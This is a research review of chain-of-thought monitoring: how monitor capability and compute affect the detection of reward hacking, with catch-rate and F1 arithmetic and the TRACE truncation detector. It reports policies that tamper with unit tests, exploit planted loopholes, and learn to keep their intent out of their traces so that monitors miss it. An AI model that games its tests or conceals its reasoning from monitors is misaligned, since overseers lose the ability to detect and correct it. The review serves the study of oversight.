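# Monitor capability and test-time compute in detecting problems in AI reasoning

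## What a reasoning monitor does and how its success is measured

A reasoning monitor is a language model that reads the text another language model writes while working on a task and judges whether something has gone wrong. The problem may be an honest mistake, such as a false step in a proof, or misconduct, such as rewriting the tests that a program has to pass. The monitored model is called the policy, or the agent when it uses tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its working text is called its reasoning trace or chain of thought.

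Language models now commonly review an agent's actions, its trace, or both, so as to block an action before it does harm, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that these monitors are now the main way AI companies oversee their own agents internally, and that the companies often build them from their own internal models. It therefore matters whether stronger monitors, or monitors with more computation to spend, catch more problems, and whether the gain keeps pace as the policies improve.

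AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), the current official account of the field, defines the monitorability of a system as the degree to which an observer can tell what the system is doing, and whether it is functioning as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Failures to function as intended include mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. The primer cautions that many of the techniques are new, that researchers understand their limits poorly, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. Monitoring is only one part of oversight, and *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) lists it alongside auditing a model before release and investigating incidents afterwards.

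### Why models write down their reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and asking it to think out loud first tends to improve its answers. Developers of reasoning models also train them to reason at length before answering or acting, using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good final answers. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who come from AISI and several AI companies and independent research groups, argue for reading this reasoning.

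Their argument starts from how training treats the trace. The reward depends on the final answer, and the trace matters only insofar as it helps the model reach that answer. A model that stated a plan to cheat in its answer would lose reward, but stating the plan in its trace would not directly reduce the reward. The trace can therefore contain intentions that training has removed from the model's outputs. This does not apply to an older kind of model that thinks out loud only when a user asks it to, because its reasoning is part of the output and training pushes it to look helpful and harmless too.

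The other half of the argument concerns the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models. A Transformer passes each token up through a fixed stack of layers, and information can't travel back down. To carry a late result back to an early layer, the model has to write a token and read it in on the next pass. On tasks hard enough to require a chain of steps too long for one pass, the model must therefore use its written trace as working memory. Because the model learned language from human writing, it tends to use words in their usual senses, so by default people can understand the trace. Korbak and colleagues call this combination the externalized reasoning property.

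A model may write out its reasoning because it cannot do the task otherwise, or merely out of habit. Monitoring is more dependable when the task requires written reasoning. A model that plans to copy its own weights to an outside server while avoiding detection, for example, probably needs to think at length and would have trouble doing so without leaving text behind. In practice, the habit has also helped monitors. Models that exploit a flaw in their scoring have written "Let's hack" in their traces. But the habit can change with training, or when a model becomes aware that someone is reading.

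The property also guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the trace, and the incriminating part might not. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms need much reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust agents with high-stakes work. New architectures that reason in internal numbers instead of words would remove the property. Training that rewards the trace itself, known as process supervision, might teach a model to write acceptable-looking reasoning that no longer reflects how it decides. It might also make models safer, and the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, allows that it could be the right choice even if it makes the trace less informative. The argument for reading traces therefore applies to models built roughly as they were in 2025. In AISI's more recent tests of models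 before release, Taylor and colleagues found many of the properties behind monitorability weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### From transcript to alarm

In the simplest arrangement, a developer gives the monitor a prompt describing what to look for, followed by the task and the policy's trace, tool calls and final output. The monitor returns a suspicion score, say from 0 to 100, perhaps with a short explanation. Ordinary software raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The alarm might block the action, replace it with a safer one, or send the transcript to a person. An action-only monitor gets the same material without the trace, so comparing its results with the full monitor's shows how much the trace contributes.

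Experiments often change more than one of three variables at once: the monitor's capability, the monitor's test-time compute, and the policy's capability. Researchers estimate the monitor's capability from its size or benchmark results. Its test-time compute is the computation it spends on each case, not in training. The policy's capability affects both what misbehaviour is possible and how much of it appears in the written reasoning. Replacing an old monitor with a new reasoning model typically raises both capability and compute, so if the catch rate then improves, researchers cannot tell which of them helped. The policy has test-time compute too, and letting it write more may leave more evidence, which is a separate effect from giving the monitor longer to read.

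Monitorability therefore depends partly on the monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines the term as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system, and notes that the typical monitor is a frontier agent. By that definition, a better monitor can make a policy more monitorable even if the policy itself doesn't change.

Developers can use more compute on monitoring in several ways, such as letting the monitor reason for longer before it scores a transcript, or having it read the same transcript several times and averaging the scores. If the errors of the readings are independent, the average of *n* scores has 1/*n* of the variance of a single score. Averaging therefore reduces random errors, but it doesn't correct a blind spot that all the readings share.

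For long transcripts, the software can also cut the text into pieces and have the monitor read each one closely. The monitor may then miss a fault that is visible only across several pieces, and false alarms add up. If it wrongly flags 1% of innocent pieces, independently, it will flag an innocent session of 20 pieces about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰). A monitor with tools can run code, for example to repeat a calculation or check whether the tests really pass, instead of trusting the policy's account. Korbak and colleagues suggest letting the monitor question the agent as well. In 2025 they described most earlier work as simply prompting a less capable model to act as monitor, and they left the use of more test-time compute to future research.

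Finally, a monitor that needs few resources can read everything and pass only the suspicious cases to a reviewer that needs more. OpenAI monitors its own agents this way. None of these methods helps if the transcript lacks evidence of the problem. When transcripts with and without a problem look exactly alike, more reading cannot raise detection above a mathematical limit.

### Counting catches and false alarms

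The catch rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of problematic cases that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Researchers also report specificity, or the true negative rate, which is the share of innocent cases that it does not flag.

A monitor's catch rate means little by itself, because lowering the threshold for flagging a session raises both the catch rate and the false positive rate. A monitor that flags every session catches 100% of the bad ones. Catch rates are therefore comparable only at equal false positive rates. Suppose one monitor catches 80% of bad sessions and flags 5% of innocent ones, while another catches 90% and flags 20%. If lowering the first monitor's threshold until it also flags 20% of innocent sessions raises its catch rate to 95%, the first monitor is better at that false positive rate,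 and the second's higher catch rate came from its looser threshold.

Two common measures fold both kinds of error into one number. Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the specificity, so a monitor that guesses at random scores 50%. F1 uses precision, the share of alarms that are real, and is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

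The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a monitor needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. Precision depends on how common bad cases are, so F1 does too. The table works through this for the first monitor above, using invented figures for three thresholds.

| Threshold | Catch rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy | F1 if half of sessions are bad | F1 if 1 in 1,000 is bad | Share of alarms that are real if 1 in 1,000 is bad |
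|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 55% | 1% | 77% | 0.71 | 0.095 | 5.2% |
| 70 | 80% | 5% | 87.5% | 0.86 | 0.031 | 1.6% |
| 40 | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 0.88 | 0.009 | 0.5% |

Balanced accuracy gives the two lower thresholds the same score, although one produces four times as many false alarms. Ranking the thresholds by F1 gives one order when half the sessions in the test set are bad and the reverse order when bad sessions are rare. Many experiments use test sets with a large share of bad cases because testing on rare events is slow and expensive, but F1 scores from these test sets do not carry over to deployment.

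In the middle row, 1 in 1,000 sessions is bad, so 100,000 sessions include 100 bad ones. The monitor catches 80 of these, but it also flags 5% of the 99,900 innocent sessions, or 4,995. Of its 5,075 alarms, only 80, or about 1.6%, are real. The share is this low despite the monitor's balanced accuracy of 87.5% because innocent sessions so heavily outnumber bad ones that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than catches.

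Whether this is tolerable depends on what each alarm leads to. If each one takes up an engineer's afternoon, the system is useless. If it only makes the policy try the step again, a high false positive rate may be acceptable, as Korbak and colleagues point out. A second reviewer can also reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose a more expensive model with a catch rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% reads the 5,075 flagged sessions, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's. It confirms 72 of the real cases and wrongly confirms about 50 other sessions, so about 59% of the remaining alarms are real. The overall catch rate drops from 80% to 72%, because the second model rejects some real cases and can't recover those the first monitor missed. Assuming independence is also optimistic, since two models trained on similar data may well wrongly flag the same sessions.

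All of these measures require knowing which cases are bad. In an experiment, researchers can plant the faults or choose tasks where they can check the answer. In deployment, nobody has a full list of what the monitor missed, so a developer can count confirmed alarms but only estimate the catch rate.

### Faithful traces and useful traces

A trace is faithful if it reflects what caused the answer, and useful to a monitor if it contains enough information for the monitor to reach the right verdict. A trace can leave out the real cause and still contain evidence of it, for example when a model fails at a problem for several pages and then gives the correct answer without any steps leading to it. A trace might also record every step of a physics problem accurately but be of no use to a monitor that cannot follow the physics.

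Researchers usually test faithfulness by giving the model a question along with a hint about the answer. When the answer shows that the model used the hint, they check whether the trace mentions it. Anthropic found in such experiments that traces often left the hint out, and that on average this happened more often with harder questions. The company called this discouraging for plans to monitor models through their traces.

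METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) instead examines whether traces contain enough information for monitoring in practice. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gave three models mathematics problems with whole-number answers that were too hard to guess. It kept only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so when the model was given a clue, a correct answer had to come from the clue. The researchers wrote 131 clues. Some were trivial and others took work to use, such as a riddle inside an email exchange whose solution was four less than the answer.

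METR scored the traces by two standards. Strict faithfulness requires the model to acknowledge the clue in its trace. Relaxed faithfulness is also satisfied if the trace shows every major step of the reasoning, even if the model gives a false account of where those steps came from. In METR's example, a model claims it dreamed that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23, which is the same calculation as in the clue. This trace meets only the relaxed standard, but a monitor would have little trouble interpreting it. The models did not reliably meet the strict standard even on complex clues, but METR found only three plausible failures of the relaxed standard in 21,272 runs where the clue was too hard to use without written reasoning.

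METR then tested detection directly, using OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as the detector. The detector saw the problem, the trace and the output but not the clue, and had to decide whether the policy had really solved the problem. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue, with a false positive rate of 3.8%. Strict faithfulness was often low on clues so easy that the models didn't need to write about them, but the catch rate on those clues still averaged 99%.

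This is strong evidence that an unfaithful trace can be useful, but weaker evidence that the detector would work well enough as a deployed monitor. If 1 run in 1,000 used a clue, about 2.5% of the detector's alarms would be real. The false positive rate was only 0.05% on the runs that METR used to develop the detector, and at that rate two in three alarms would be real under the same assumption. The rate rose when the researchers used new and more varied prompts and averaged over all the models, and deployment is more varied still.

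Other work supports the view that hint tests understate what traces contain. Dhoot repeated an experiment by Emmons and colleagues on 11 models from six families and found that models often followed simple hints without saying so, but seldom did this with hints that required computation. This need not contradict Anthropic's result, since a hard question can come with an easy hint, which a model has good reason to use and no need to write about. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman, 2025) shows that different tests give different results. For some models, more than half of the traces that a hint test had marked unfaithful were faithful by other measures. Larger token budgets also made the models mention the hints much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings, so some of the apparent concealment was due to limited space.

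*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a method that doesn't require a hint. A language model scores traces for legibility (whether a reader can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain the reasoning that the answer needs). Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored above 99% for legibility on difficult tasks. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, because a trace can be readable and contain all the reasoning the answer needs while leaving out a motive.

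In METR's experiment, the models mostly ignored the clues when left to themselves, so the researchers wrote a rather unnatural prompt to make the models follow them. They acknowledge that this may have led the models to mention the clues more than they otherwise would. METR also used only one detector, a fairly strong model, so there is no result from a weaker or stronger monitor to compare with the 99.3%.

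## GPT-4o reading the reasoning of the stronger o3-mini

A few months before METR's clue experiment, OpenAI tested a weaker monitor, GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that answers without a long reasoning stage. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o monitored a frontier reasoning model during that model's training. OpenAI places the monitored model in the same class as its reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, which are better at programming than GPT-4o.

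The policy worked on programming tasks. For each task, it received a partly finished code repository and an instruction to make all the unit tests pass. (Unit tests are short programs that check whether individual parts of the code behave correctly.) It alternated between writing out its reasoning and taking actions such as opening or editing a file. A model can make tests pass by finishing the code, but it can also interfere with the tests, which is a form of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring). In one run, the policy wrote in its trace that it could add a function to skip every test, and then added it. During training, it found two hacks that worked in nearly every environment. Each time, the hacking rate climbed steeply until OpenAI's staff noticed and fixed the bugs that allowed the hack.

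OpenAI used only a simple prompt to turn GPT-4o into a monitor. This full monitor saw the policy's trace, actions and final output. OpenAI also ran an action-only monitor. The company's chart shows many hacks that only the full monitor caught, while those that only the action-only monitor caught are barely visible. OpenAI concludes that the monitor is far more effective with the trace than without it.

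The announcement gives neither catch rates nor false positive rates, and it does not explain how OpenAI determined which runs were hacks. A monitor that simply flagged more runs, including innocent ones, could produce a similar chart. But the policy often stated its plans so plainly that looser flagging probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The chart is still better evidence that the trace helped than of how much it helped. METR later measured the value of the trace for GPT-5, another OpenAI model.

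### Why a weaker model could do the job

A monitor that sees only a code change has to work out what the program is for, what each test was supposed to check, and whether the new code really does it. That takes considerable programming skill, perhaps nearly as much as writing the code. Understanding a sentence that proposes to skip all the tests takes only ordinary reading. OpenAI gives the example of a bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code, which would be very hard to find from the code but easy to suspect if the policy's reasoning mentioned it. OpenAI expects the advantage of reading the trace to grow as agents' actions become more complex. That prediction depends on policies continuing to write down their plans, and later frontier models write down less.

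Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, treat whether an output is a hack as determined by the task and the output together, so an ideal reader of the output would not need the trace. But they acknowledge that the relevant information may be easier to extract from the trace than from the output, a practical advantage that their analysis leaves out. GPT-4o seems to have benefited from this advantage. The evidence of cheating was already in the code changes, but the trace put it in a form that a model weaker at programming could use.

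The experiment supports the claim that access to the reasoning can make up for a monitor's lower capability when the policy writes down what it intends to do. This is narrower than the claim that a weak monitor is good enough. OpenAI varied what the monitor could see but used the same monitor model throughout, so the experiment can't show how much a more capable monitor would have added, with or without the trace. A monitor that could program as well as the policy might have caught many of the same hacks from the code changes alone, in which case the trace would have helped it less.

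### When the plan is not in the trace

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, compared a weaker and a stronger monitor on policies that mostly did not state their plans. They trained three open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, on three tasks. For each task they trained one copy of the model with a reward that matched the instructions and another copy with a faulty reward that favoured something else:

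- When the instructions set a word limit, the faulty reward favoured answers that exceeded it.
- When the model had to compare two responses that people liked equally, the faulty reward favoured the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude.
- On programming problems, the faulty reward favoured solutions that passed some of the tests but not all.

Nobody penalised the policies for anything in their traces. The monitor saw the purpose of the task, the prompt and the trace, but not the output. It had to decide whether the policy was pursuing the stated purpose or a different one. The policies trained on the faulty rewards hacked in 87% of runs on average, but the stronger monitor, gpt-5.6-luna, flagged only 18% of the hacking runs. The traces were mostly about the instructions. On the length task, for example, a policy could reason about staying within the limit and then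 write three times as much.

Yan and Hewitt also scored how well the monitor could distinguish the policy trained with the faulty reward from the one trained with the correct reward. The score is the share of the first policy's runs that the monitor flagged, multiplied by the share of the second policy's runs that it passed. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. Replacing the weaker monitor, gpt-4.1-mini, with gpt-5.6-luna raised the average score by 0.12, to only 0.17.

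The gain came entirely from traces that contained usable evidence. Some programming traces included a draft of the solution, which the stronger monitor could check against the problem. On the length task, it caught more of the traces that listed many topics to cover, a sign that the answer would be long. On the comparison task, the traces rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response, and the stronger monitor caught no more hacks than the weaker one. In some programming runs, the trace had shrunk to a phrase such as "Output code", which leaves any monitor with very little to read.

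Changing the content of the traces had a much larger effect. Yan and Hewitt gave a language model a sample of outputs and rewards from the first round of training and asked it to describe what the reward seemed to favour. They then retrained the policy from scratch, with this description in the prompt for half of the runs, so that the policy learned to mention the reward in its reasoning. With the same monitor, the catch rate rose from 18% to 85%. The table gives averages over the three policies.

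| Task | Hacking rate, original training | Score, original training | Score, after training with the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 100% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Comparing responses | 98% | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Programming | 62% | 0.17 | 0.82 |

The method also caused more false alarms on correctly trained policies, mostly on the comparison task, and one pair of monitors is weak evidence about monitor capability in general. But the average score rose by 0.42 when the traces became more informative, compared with 0.12 when the monitor improved. The comparison task suggests a reason, since its traces contained nothing more for a better monitor to find.

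OpenAI's policy stated its hacks in its reasoning while these policies mostly didn't, probably in part because the hacks were so different. Sabotaging the tests in a repository takes several steps that are useful to plan in writing, such as finding the right file and deciding what to change. Exceeding a word limit or preferring one company's responses takes no planning. This fits the argument by Korbak and colleagues that monitoring is most dependable when the task requires written reasoning. The programming task fits that argument less well, since failing only some of the tests seems to require planning, although a careless solution will often do this too.

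### Training a policy against its monitor

If a monitor can recognise a stated plan to cheat, a developer might want to use it during training by lowering the policy's reward whenever it triggers the monitor. When OpenAI tried this, the policy completed more tasks honestly and cheated less than a policy trained without the penalty. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating because the policy had learned to leave its intent out of its trace.

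A policy can avoid a penalty from the monitor either by stopping the hack or by no longer mentioning it in its reasoning, and the monitor's verdict is the same in both cases. If the hack still earns a reward, the policy earns more reward by only dropping the mention. The developer sees fewer alarms but can't tell from that how much of the cheating has stopped.

In this part of the experiment, the monitor read only the trace, because OpenAI wanted to study the pressure on the trace in isolation. OpenAI notes that some of the hacks could escape detection only because of this restriction. In its example, the policy changed a test so that it would always pass, and the change is plainly visible in the record of its actions. A monitor that could read that record might still catch the hack, but it would have to judge code, a task that depends heavily on its own programming ability and on which GPT-4o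 had done worse.

For a monitor that sees only the prompt and the trace, Anwar and colleagues derive a limit that no improvement in the monitor can lift. Let X be the prompt, Z the trace and Y the fact of whether the output is a hack. Let δ be the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading the trace as well as the prompt. Then

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

The conditional mutual information, I(Y; Z | X), measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about Y for a reader who already knows the prompt. If the trace contains no information about the hack beyond what is in the prompt, the term and the gain are both zero. If it contains 0.005 nats (the natural unit of information), the trace can add at most 10 percentage points of accuracy. The bound is useful only when the trace contains little information, because at 0.69 nats, the maximum for a yes-or-no question, it would allow a gain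 of more than 100 points.

Real monitors fall short of the ideal, and a stronger monitor can reduce part of the shortfall. Anwar and colleagues divide it into an information gap, which is large when the monitor wrongly predicts from the trace what the policy will output, and an elicitation error, which is large when the monitor would fail to recognise a hack even if it knew the output. Greater monitor capability and more test-time compute reduce the elicitation error. To reduce the information gap, a developer needs a monitor that better predicts the particular policy, such as one trained on samples of its work. Using the policy to monitor itself removes the information gap. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, so better monitors should still help where the trace contains evidence of a hack.

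They also trained policies against a monitor. The policies and the monitor were small models with 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were programming, difficult mathematics, and translating mathematical statements into Lean, a computer-checkable formal language. Each task had a flaw in its scoring. When the training reward included the monitor's approval, the monitor became less accurate on all three tasks and the policies continued to hack. On the programming task, the policy hacked less for about the first 400 training steps, then resumed once it had learned to evade the monitor. On mathematics and Lean, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even when its verdict didn't affect the reward, which agrees with Yan and Hewitt's finding that a faulty reward for outputs is enough to produce uninformative traces.

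Anwar and colleagues rated the traces for legibility and coverage, the same two qualities that *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* uses. Legibility stayed close to the maximum of 4. When they added the monitor's approval to the reward, coverage rose from 0.81 to 1.67 on programming and from 2.13 to 3.27 on mathematics, even though the monitor was wrong more often. A developer who tracked only these scores would have thought that monitoring was getting easier. Training can also preserve the evidence in the traces. An additional reward for traces that made the policy's output more predictable kept the monitor's accuracy high on programming and mathematics, though it helped less on Lean.

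### Pressure that nobody intended

OpenAI recommends that developers avoid strong training pressure on the reasoning traces of frontier models. It has kept to this commitment for its own models, and Korbak, Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI restated it when they introduced a further measurement for GPT-5.4 Thinking. But the pressure can also be indirect. Korbak and colleagues point out that using a monitor to find and patch hacks may shape the traces over many training runs. The patches remove hacks that are visible in the traces, so the hacks that survive may be the least visible ones.

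Companies have also accidentally applied direct pressure to reasoning traces. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines OpenAI's discovery that models scoring its training runs had been able to see the traces of several released models. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the traces in 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI checked for damage and thinks a substantial effect is unlikely. Redwood mostly agrees, and its reviewer says the checks removed about 80% of the concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models.

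The reviewer's remaining worry is about rare statements. Suppose a policy's reasoning mentions a wish to gain power in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the scoring model penalizes only those runs. Training could remove these mentions without changing the rest of the reasoning, and OpenAI's checks might not detect the change. The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed statements of this kind at perhaps 3%. Even if it did, he expects that the trace would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging. The more likely loss is early evidence that the model had such goals.

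## Three monitor sizes against reward-hacking models of increasing size

OpenAI used a single monitor model, and Yan and Hewitt compared two. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested three open-weight Qwen2.5 models as monitors, with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.) They also varied the size of the policy to see how detection changed with both sizes.

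The policies solved hard mathematics problems. During reinforcement learning, an automatic checker gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and the researchers planted one of two loopholes:

- The correct answer stood in front of the question, disguised as a problem number. A question about triangles in a cube, for example, began with "24", which was the answer.
- The checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer.

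The researchers trained four models on each loophole, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, 7B and 14B, for eight policies in total. They also trained honest counterparts without a loophole. Each policy and its counterpart then answered the same problems with the loophole in place, and the monitors judged only the responses that earned the reward. The researchers identified hacks either by replacing the hint with a wrong one and checking whether the policy then failed, or by rescoring the answer with a checker that had no flaw. The labels therefore don't depend on anyone's reading of the trace.

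In the paper's examples, the hacked traces look like ordinary attempts. On the cube problem, a policy miscounted, arrived at −20, wrote that this was clearly incorrect, and then "re-evaluated" the total to 24 without deriving it. On another problem, a policy trained with the flawed checker reached 22 in its reasoning but answered −22.

### Gains from a larger monitor

Larger monitors had higher F1 scores against all eight policies, but Wang and colleagues judged the improvement from 14 to 72 billion parameters not significant for a fivefold increase in size. Their chart comparing the three monitors does not give exact scores, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its magnitude. In a related test, they report that the 72B monitor's F1 levelled off near 0.7 against the 3B Qwen policy trained with hints.

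A larger model also does more computation per token, roughly in proportion to its parameter count. The 72B monitor therefore used about five times as much compute per transcript as the 14B one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of capability from that of compute. The experiment did not vary how long the monitors reasoned.

The modest gain makes more sense given that the monitor in that related test identified hacking mostly from logical errors in the trace. A more capable monitor finds more of these errors. But when a policy reasons normally and then puts a minus sign in front of its answer, the reasoning contains no unusual error to find, and Wang and colleagues describe such traces as almost indistinguishable from honest ones. The limit that Anwar and colleagues derived matters most in cases like this.

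### Larger policies were harder to catch

Stronger policies were harder for every monitor to catch. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the reasoning, since larger policies write better solutions and a monitor has more trouble telling a convincing fake solution from an honest one. This is consistent with a monitor that relies on logical errors, because policies that are better at mathematics make fewer of them.

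The experiment doesn't isolate this explanation, however. The researchers did not measure the quality of the traces or hold it constant across policies, and the policies differed in other ways, including how they hacked. Under the flawed checker, the 72B monitor did especially badly on the 3B and 14B Qwen policies, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the trick of adding a minus sign to an otherwise intact solution. The 3B policy was among the smallest in the experiment, so superior reasoning can hardly explain why it was hard to catch. There was also only one policy for each combination of model and loophole, so an accident of training, such as which trick a policy found, could look like an effect of size.

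The mix of test cases may have differed too. A stronger honest counterpart solves more problems, which adds innocent responses to the test set and lowers F1 even if the monitor performs just as well. For example, if a monitor catches 70% of 500 hacks and flags 20% of innocent responses, going from 500 innocent responses to 1,000 lowers its F1 from 0.74 to 0.67. Unless the researchers balanced the sets, this could explain some of the decline. A cleaner test of their explanation would be to rewrite one set of hacked solutions at several levels of quality and check whether the same monitor misses more of the polished ones.

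The largest monitor also had far more parameters than any policy, 24 times as many as the smallest policies and five times as many as the largest. Only the 7B monitor was tested on a policy larger than itself. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and worry that policies will escape detection as the gap narrows. That is plausible, but it extrapolates beyond the experiment, in which no policy came close to the size of the 72B monitor. In OpenAI's work, GPT-4o caught a stronger policy that wrote its plans down, so a monitor doesn't always need to be more capable than the policy. Parameter count is also a crude proxy for capability. METR instead uses time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

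### Exploits that need written working

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the policy's size fixed and made the exploit take more work. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with openly worded hints ("The correct answer is") that gave either the answer or a calculation that produced it, such as 3×3+3 instead of 12. They measured the catch rates of the 14B and 72B monitors and included the flawed checker for comparison.

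| Loophole | Catch rate, 14B monitor | Catch rate, 72B monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts negative numbers | 45% | 54% |
| Direct hint | 45% | 65% |
| Hint needing one step | 68% | 90% |
| Hint needing two steps | 71% | 93% |
| Hint needing three steps | 89% | 96% |

The 72B monitor caught nearly all the hacks that took several steps of calculation but missed about a third of those that used a direct hint. The 14B monitor's catch rate was 44 percentage points higher on three-step hints than on direct ones, while switching to the 72B monitor raised the catch rate on direct hints by only 20 points.

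The likely reason is the externalized reasoning property that Korbak and colleagues describe. A policy can copy "12" into its answer without writing anything down first, but a longer calculation may not fit into one pass through the network, in which case the policy has to write down intermediate results. The monitor then sees arithmetic unrelated to the problem. A single step probably fits into one pass, though, so the jump from 65% to 90% may be due as much to the policy's habit of writing out sums as to any need to do so.

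Direct hints were also the easiest to learn. The policy came close to the maximum reward with them within a few training steps. Each added step of calculation slowed learning, but the policy eventually learned to exploit every version. If a training environment contains several loopholes, a policy will therefore probably find the simplest one first, which is also the least likely to show in its trace.

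In the table, the 72B monitor's catch rate was at least 20 points higher than the 14B monitor's on three of the five loopholes, which seems to conflict with the finding that the larger monitor improved little on the smaller one. But the table gives no false positive rates, so some of the gain may come from the 72B monitor flagging traces more readily. The hints in this test were also openly worded, and all the traces came from one size of policy. The 65% catch rate for direct hints is far below the 99% that METR's detector achieved on easy clues. This could be because METR's detector, o3, was a much stronger model, or because the policies that Wang and colleagues tested, unlike METR's, had been through training with the loophole.

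The argument from necessity also depends on the exploit itself needing the chain of thought. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, examine cases where the task needs a chain of thought but the influence that a monitor is looking for may not. They tested four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families on difficult but harmless tasks, including medical diagnosis. To ensure that the chain of thought was necessary, they selected answers that the model had a less than 1% chance of giving without one.

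They then compared the model's answers with and without a particular fact in the prompt. If a model reaches the correct diagnosis in 50% of attempts when the prompt includes the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't, at least a fifth of its correct answers with that fact included (10 of every 50) depended on it. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers and a clinical attribute at least 24%, but the traces almost never mentioned either influence. A model may, for example, need to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, but then account for the patient's sex in a single pass, without writing.

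Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become dependable when the influence itself takes many consecutive passes to process. Hints that needed several steps come closer to meeting this condition, while direct hints don't meet it at all. A developer who wants to know whether a monitor will catch a certain kind of misconduct therefore has to consider how much reasoning the misconduct requires, since even a hard task can allow a hack that takes almost no reasoning.

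### Detecting a shortcut by interrupting the policy

For hacks that leave little in the trace, Wang and colleagues propose a detector that does not read the reasoning at all. It rests on the assumption that exploiting a loophole takes less effort than solving the problem. A policy that already has its answer can write a long and respectable solution, so the length of the trace says little about effort. But if someone interrupts it early, it can still give an answer that earns the reward, while an honest policy usually can't. The method is called TRACE, for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation, and for a mathematics problem it works as follows:

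1. Cut the policy's trace at successive points, measured as percentages of its length.
2. At each cut, add the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so that the policy has to answer immediately.
3. Sample five answers, score them with the same reward that the policy trained on, including its flaw, and record the share that earn the reward.
4. Plot these shares against the percentage of the trace that the policy had to work with, and take the area under the curve. This area is the TRACE score.

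Suppose that the researchers cut two traces at five points each, with these invented results.

| Share of the trace kept | Honest policy, answers rewarded | Hacking policy, answers rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 40% | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 60% | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 80% | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 100% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Each cut stands for a fifth of the trace, so the area is approximately the average of the five shares. For the honest policy this is (0 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 1) / 5 = 0.36, and for the hacking policy it is (0.8 + 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 1) / 5 = 0.92. Both policies end with a rewarded answer, but the hacking policy needed very little of its reasoning to reach one.

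Wang and colleagues set the threshold for a high score at the policy's average score before reinforcement learning, assuming the policy was not yet hacking at that point. If that average were 0.45, the method would flag only the second trace. One of the paper's real examples is a puzzle about a horse on a chessboard, with the hinted answer 0. When interrupted early, the honest model guessed 13, 30, 2, 31 and 6, while the hacking model answered 0 all five times.

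Wang and colleagues report that TRACE detected hacks better than the monitors, with gains of more than 65% over the 72B monitor in mathematics and more than 30% over a 32B monitor in programming. Most of these tests compared a hacking policy with a separate honest one, so a detector might have picked up on another difference between the two. The researchers therefore tested TRACE on the responses of single policies as well. With the 3B Qwen policy trained on hints, it reached an F1 of nearly 1.0, against about 0.7 for the 72B monitor. In a similar programming test, where the prompt contained the solution, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the 32B monitor less than 0.1, because the policy's justifications for the copied code looked reasonable. TRACE also exceeded 0.8 when only a quarter or a half of the training problems had a loophole, which is closer to what a developer might face.

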